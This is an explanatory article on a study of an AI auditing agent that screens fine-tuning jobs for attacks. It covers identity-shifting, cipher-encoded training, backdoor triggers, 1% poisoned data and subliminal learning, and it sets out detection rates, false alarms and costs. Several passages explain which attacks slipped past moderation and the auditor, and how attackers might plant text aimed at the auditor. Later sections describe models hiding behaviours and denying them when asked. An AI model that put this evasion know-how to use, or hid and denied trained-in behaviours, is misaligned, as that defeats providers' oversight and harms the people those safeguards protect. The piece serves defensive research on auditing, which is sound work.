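The researchers trained all 13 test models through OpenAI's service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Five of the eight attacks were identity-shifting, NOICE, the two encodings from 2024 and a version of subliminal learning with a misaligned teacher model.

The sixth attack used insecure code, from a set that Betley and colleagues published in 2025, to produce emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. The seventh tied similar code to a backdoor, a hidden trigger like the one Qi and colleagues had trained into GPT-3.5 Turbo. The eighth hid identity-shifting examples in a file of ordinary conversations, where they made up 1% of the data.

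The harmless jobs used Alpaca, a collection of conversations called HelpSteer, protein data, text in Kashmiri, and insecure programs written for teaching. The teaching file closely resembles the one used in the emergent misalignment attack, since both are full of insecure code. But its requests include a legitimate purpose for the code, such as a security course, and training on it does not make a model misbehave more widely.

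OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack files. It flagged examples in the NOICE file and the 1% file, but both were built from HelpSteer, and the tool flags 10.75% of HelpSteer alone. None of the flagged lines in the 1% file belonged to the attack. A provider that ranked these 13 jobs by their share of flagged examples would therefore have put a harmless job near the top and most of the attacks at the bottom.

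### Detection with different tools

The researchers audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows the share of harmful-model audits in which the agent scored the model high enough to flag it, at three false positive rates.

| Tools | At 0% | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
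| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| File, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| File, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| File, questions, adapted benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
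| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The setup in the first row is closest to how a provider usually tests a finished model, and it caught fewer than one attack in five at a 1% false positive rate. Only questioning the model worked even less well, because an agent that hasn't read the training file doesn't know what to ask. The training file was the most useful single source of information.

The agent did slightly worse when it could both inspect the file and question the models than when it could only inspect the file, probably because questioning also let it find small faults in harmless models.

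The two left-hand columns also depend heavily on a few harmless audits. With all tools, a threshold of 9 gave the 1% false positive rate and caught 90 of the 160 harmful audits. Raising the threshold to remove the one false alarm cut that to 10. The problem is worse in the row above, where at least one harmless audit must have scored as high as any harmful one. Adding Python to that set of tools appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but the two sets differ by less than a percentage point in the right-hand column. Most of the apparent gain must come from how one or two harmless audits happened to score.

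### Asking in the form that the file taught

In attack-specific elicitation, the agent tested a model with requests in the form of its training data. Depending on the attack, it included the standing instruction from the training file, added the backdoor's trigger or wrote the request in the customer's cipher. Its reports on individual audits show how much these requests changed the result.

| Attack | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers to requests in the form of the training data |
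|---|---|---|
| Identity-shifting | 10.0% | 84.0% |
| NOICE | 0.7% | 31.3% |
| Backdoor | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| 1% share of bad data | 2.3% | 51.0% |
| Hidden text | 14.3% | 34.7% |

The model trained on Alpaca, a harmless file, gave harmful answers to 7.3% of plain requests. The NOICE, backdoor and 1% models had lower rates, so no cut-off based on plain requests could have blocked those three and let the Alpaca model through. On the adapted requests, all five attacked models scored far above the Alpaca model.

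Some instructions might draw harmful answers even from a model that nobody has tampered with, so the agent needs the original model as a control to measure the effect of fine-tuning. In the audit of the 1% file, the original model gave harmful answers to 5.3% of requests under the obedient-role instruction, and the fine-tuned model did so for 51.0%.

When the training data is in cipher, the agent also has to work out the cipher. In one audit, it read three examples from the file, worked out the letter cipher and sent an encoded harmful request to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original model replied that the message looked scrambled. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher, which the agent decoded. In 2024, GPT-4 had not been able to learn the cipher from examples.

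At a 1% false positive rate, the agent's detection rate was 47.7% with the adapted benchmark and 35.6% with the standard one, a difference of about 19 audits out of 160. At a 5% false positive rate, the choice of benchmark made no difference. The agent could apparently suspect most of these jobs from the file alone, and the adapted test supplied evidence strong enough for a score of 9 or 10.

### Which attacks got through

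With all tools and a threshold of 9, the agent caught each attack in at least some of its 20 audits. It did worst on subliminal learning. When it flagged that model, it often suspected that the request for only numbers was a way around the refusals, so it reached the right verdict without finding the trait hidden in the numbers. In one audit that scored only 6, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.3% of the benchmark and the original to 5.3%, so the benchmark showed no increase in harmful answers.

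The hidden-text scheme was harder than the letter cipher, since the agent had to track word order over a long passage. The agent missed the 1% file until it had the summary tool, because an auditor who opens a few lines of a large file will probably see only ordinary ones. The backdoored model received some of the highest scores. Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude had probably read about backdoored models during its own training. If so, the agent succeeded partly because the attack was familiar, and it might be more likely to miss one that nobody has written about.

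The 56.2% is an average over eight attacks that the researchers weighted equally. A real attacker would choose one of the harder ones.

The test set also leaves out the attack that Davies and colleagues designed. The agent might have trouble with it, because the summary tool only copies lines that look suspicious. The agent would have to spot the pattern while reading individual examples and then test it on forbidden questions. It has the tools to run that test, but the study doesn't show whether it would spot the pattern.

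### One false alarm in 100 audits

The 1% false positive rate means one of the 100 harmless audits scored 9 or more. If those audits were 100 independent draws from the provider's honest customers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

The audits were not independent, because the agent audited each of five models 20 times. Repeating an audit shows how much the agent's score varies on one job but gives little evidence about the next customer's job. Even if the agent regularly misjudged none of five honest jobs, it could still, at the same confidence level, regularly misjudge as many as 45% of all honest jobs.

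The researchers also set the threshold on the same audits they used to measure the error rate, so the rate on new jobs could be higher. But they chose some of the five as hard cases. Protein sequences and Kashmiri are probably more confusing than the files most businesses upload, so an ordinary customer's risk might be lower than 1%.

The risk of a false alarm adds up for customers who fine-tune repeatedly. If the false-alarm rate were 1% per audit and audits were independent, a business that updates its model every month would have about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

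### A thousand honest customers and 56 attackers

Suppose that a provider receives 100,000 jobs, that 100 of them are malicious, and that it audits each one once with all tools. It would catch about 56 of the malicious jobs and flag about 999 harmless ones. If π is the share of jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged job is malicious is

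$$\Pr(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With π at 0.1%, d at 56.2% and f at 1%, about 5% of flagged jobs, or one in 19, would be malicious. This share depends heavily on π, and nobody outside the providers knows its real value. The share would be 36% if one job in 100 were malicious, and about 0.6% if one in 10,000 were.

Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. An agent that caught all 100 attackers at the same false positive rate would still flag about ten honest jobs for every malicious one. For half of the flagged jobs to be malicious at the present detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06%, or one honest job in 1,800.

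Measuring a rate that low takes a large test. If an agent audits n harmless jobs without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so a provider would need more than 5,000 different harmless jobs to be reasonably sure. The fine-tuning jobs in the study cost $120 each on average, so training that many would cost an outside team over $600,000, before the cost of the audits. A provider could avoid the training cost by using models its customers have already trained, but someone would have to confirm that those jobs were harmless.

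Blocking all 1,055 flagged jobs automatically would be unfair to nearly everyone affected, so people would have to review them. The agent's report makes that easier than a bare score would, because it usually includes what the agent found in the file, what it asked the two models and how they answered. In the backdoor audit, the report identified the exact trigger, and a reviewer could confirm the finding in minutes by sending the same request with and without it. At 15 minutes a report, one person could review all the flagged jobs in about seven working weeks, which is manageable for a large company. Staying attentive may be harder, because 18 of every 19 reports concern an honest customer.

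Review doesn't catch the 44 attackers the agent missed. Someone who can open new accounts could also submit the job again. If each audit were independent and had a 56.2% chance of detecting the attack, there would be an 82% chance that at least one of three attempts would go undetected. Egler and colleagues accept that attackers could frequently evade the agent, and they say it needs more work before a provider uses it in production.

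### What an audit costs

An audit using only the file and questions took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the average price of the fine-tuning jobs in the study. This version caught 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Adding the benchmark and the summary costs more, because the benchmark sends hundreds of requests and the summary requires reading the entire file. The paper doesn't report the cost of the full audit.

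The comparison with a $120 job also understates the audit's relative cost when the customer's file is tiny. The attack by Yoon and colleagues cost less than $2 in training fees on each of the four OpenAI models they tried, and as little as $0.10 on the smallest. A $1 audit would be a large surcharge on such a job, though a provider could cover it with a minimum fee.

Egler and colleagues also ran ten audits of a job and gave the reports to an eleventh agent, which could read the full records and investigate further before it set the final score. With only the file and questions, this arrangement caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, against 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. Part of that gap may again be luck with a few harmless audits, but the gain at a 1% false alarm rate was also large, from 20.3% to 50.7%. One reason could be that a single agent sometimes gives too much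 weight to an odd example, and the eleventh agent can see that the other nine audits ignored it. This would cost a little over $10 a job. A provider could save money by auditing every job once and sending only the suspicious ones to the larger team, though the study did not test this.

### When a harmless file weakens the model

Some of the agent's reports suggest that honest customers' jobs did weaken the model's safety, although the calculation above counts every such flag as a mistake. The protein model analysed a protein's weapons potential when the agent asked, which the original model had declined to do. The Alpaca model answered a harmful request written in a common cipher, which the original model decoded and refused. The Kashmiri model tried to answer questions about bombs and poisons in Kashmiri, although its replies were mostly gibberish.

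In these audits the agent gave the protein model a 6, the Kashmiri model a 4 and the Alpaca model a 2. Those scores seem reasonable, and a threshold of 9 would have blocked none of the three jobs. At a threshold low enough to flag it, the protein job would count as a false positive, though a provider might well want to know about it.

The study is slightly inconsistent on this point. Under its threat model, a check must not disrupt legitimate customers, except when their fine-tuning turns out to be harmful by accident. But the study labels all five jobs benign in its scoring and counts any alarm on them as an error, even though some of those alarms would be correct under the threat model.

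The researchers are right to be cautious, because a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of almost any model. The Alpaca model gave harmful answers to 7.3% of the benchmark, compared with 5.3% for the original, and many of those answers were investment tips and political messages. If a few such answers were enough to fail a fine-tuning job, hardly any customer's job would pass.

Yoon and colleagues report a loss of safety too large to dismiss. They used preference data to train Llama-3.1-8B to stop refusing harmless requests, which is an ordinary thing for a business to want. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but harmful answers rose from 11.3% to 87.3%. An auditor that flagged this job would be right that the model had become unsafe, even though the customer meant no harm.

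A provider could judge whether a model is safe separately from whether the customer meant harm. It could hold back any model that answers harmful requests much more often than the original, whoever trained it, and tell the customer what went wrong, as OpenAI does when a model fails its tests. It could suspend accounts only for files that show signs of intent, such as a cipher with harmful content or a hidden trigger. The agent's single score combines the two judgements. A low threshold would do much less damage if the only consequence were a request to train again.

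### Attempts to mislead the agent

Because the agent reads text that the attacker wrote, an attacker could try to evade it in two ways. The attacker could make the file too obscure for the agent to understand, using subtler hiding schemes or triggers that depend on meaning instead of a fixed phrase. The attacker could also add text meant for the agent instead of the model being trained, such as statements that the data is harmless. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent in this second way and failed, but they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed. They report the attempt in one sentence and don't say how many variants they tried.

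Detection also depends on which model is the auditor. With the file and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, close to Claude's 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, gave the harmless jobs suitably low scores but seldom drew out harmful behaviour, so it missed the attacks. Claude was the best at drawing out harmful behaviour but also raised more false alarms. A better auditor may have the same problem, because the skill that exposes a hidden attack also exposes small weaknesses in models from harmless jobs.

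### Studies and tools since 2025

By 2026, newer models could recognise several of these attacks from the training data alone. Yoon and colleagues told five of them, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, to look for hidden malicious intent. The models flagged between 98% and 100% of the identity-shifting and NOICE examples, none of which OpenAI's moderation tool had caught. No model flagged more than 8% of the team's own preference data. The comparison includes only attack files, so it gives no false positive rate. The results suggest that an auditor who sees only the training file will miss jobs that look exactly like honest ones, and that someone must also test the trained model.

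The same study found signs that OpenAI had started to look beyond single examples. When the team submitted another known attack made of harmless data, OpenAI consistently blocked it on the GPT-4.1 models for violating its usage policies, although its public moderation tool flagged none of the examples. Yoon and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had learned to recognise the pattern.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test for auditing agents, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and deny it when asked. Success depended a great deal on how the researchers had trained the behaviour in. Models that had learned it from written documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, which is a reason not to rely on any single detection rate, including 56.2%.

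Using this benchmark, Shenoy and colleagues gave the investigating agent their introspection adapter, a set of added weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. The agent identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% when it used the next-best tool. It had ten guesses per model, and every model had a hidden behaviour, so these figures can't be compared with a detection rate at a fixed number of false alarms. An adapter like this could still be useful to a fine-tuning auditor, which otherwise has to get its first idea of what to look for from the training file.

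*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) looks for small shares of bad data by sending 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and measuring how far their internal states differ, after filtering out changes of style. In tests on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the method perfectly separated versions trained partly on harmful medical advice from clean ones, even when the advice made up 1% of the data. Tests of the model's written answers found nothing until the share reached 7.5%. The method did not flag models trained on a harmless legal persona or on random text.

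The results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary claims perfect detection at 1% across four model families, but the main experiments use only one small Qwen model, and in the comparison across families, three of the four reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 at a 5% share. Parekh estimates the false positive rate at below 2.5%, which could still mean up to about 2,500 false alarms in 100,000 jobs. It is also unclear how dangerous a model is if its answers show no harm. In the auditing study, though, the model fine-tuned on the 1% file did give harmful answers once the agent used the right form of request.

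*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) looks at the changes in a model's weights. Its tests keep the detectors fixed while the harmful share of the training varies from 1% to 100%, which suits a provider that doesn't know what share to expect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on the behaviour that an auditor suspects. A model that already has the behaviour hidden in it tends to show it more readily than one that doesn't, and this difference separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model. The auditor has to guess the behaviour first, and could do so by reading the customer's file.

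Egler and colleagues released their agent's code, so a provider could try it on its own jobs. Their co-author John Schulman works at Thinking Machines Lab, which sells fine-tuning through Tinker, but the paper does not say that the company uses the agent. OpenAI and Microsoft do not list an auditing agent among their documented checks.
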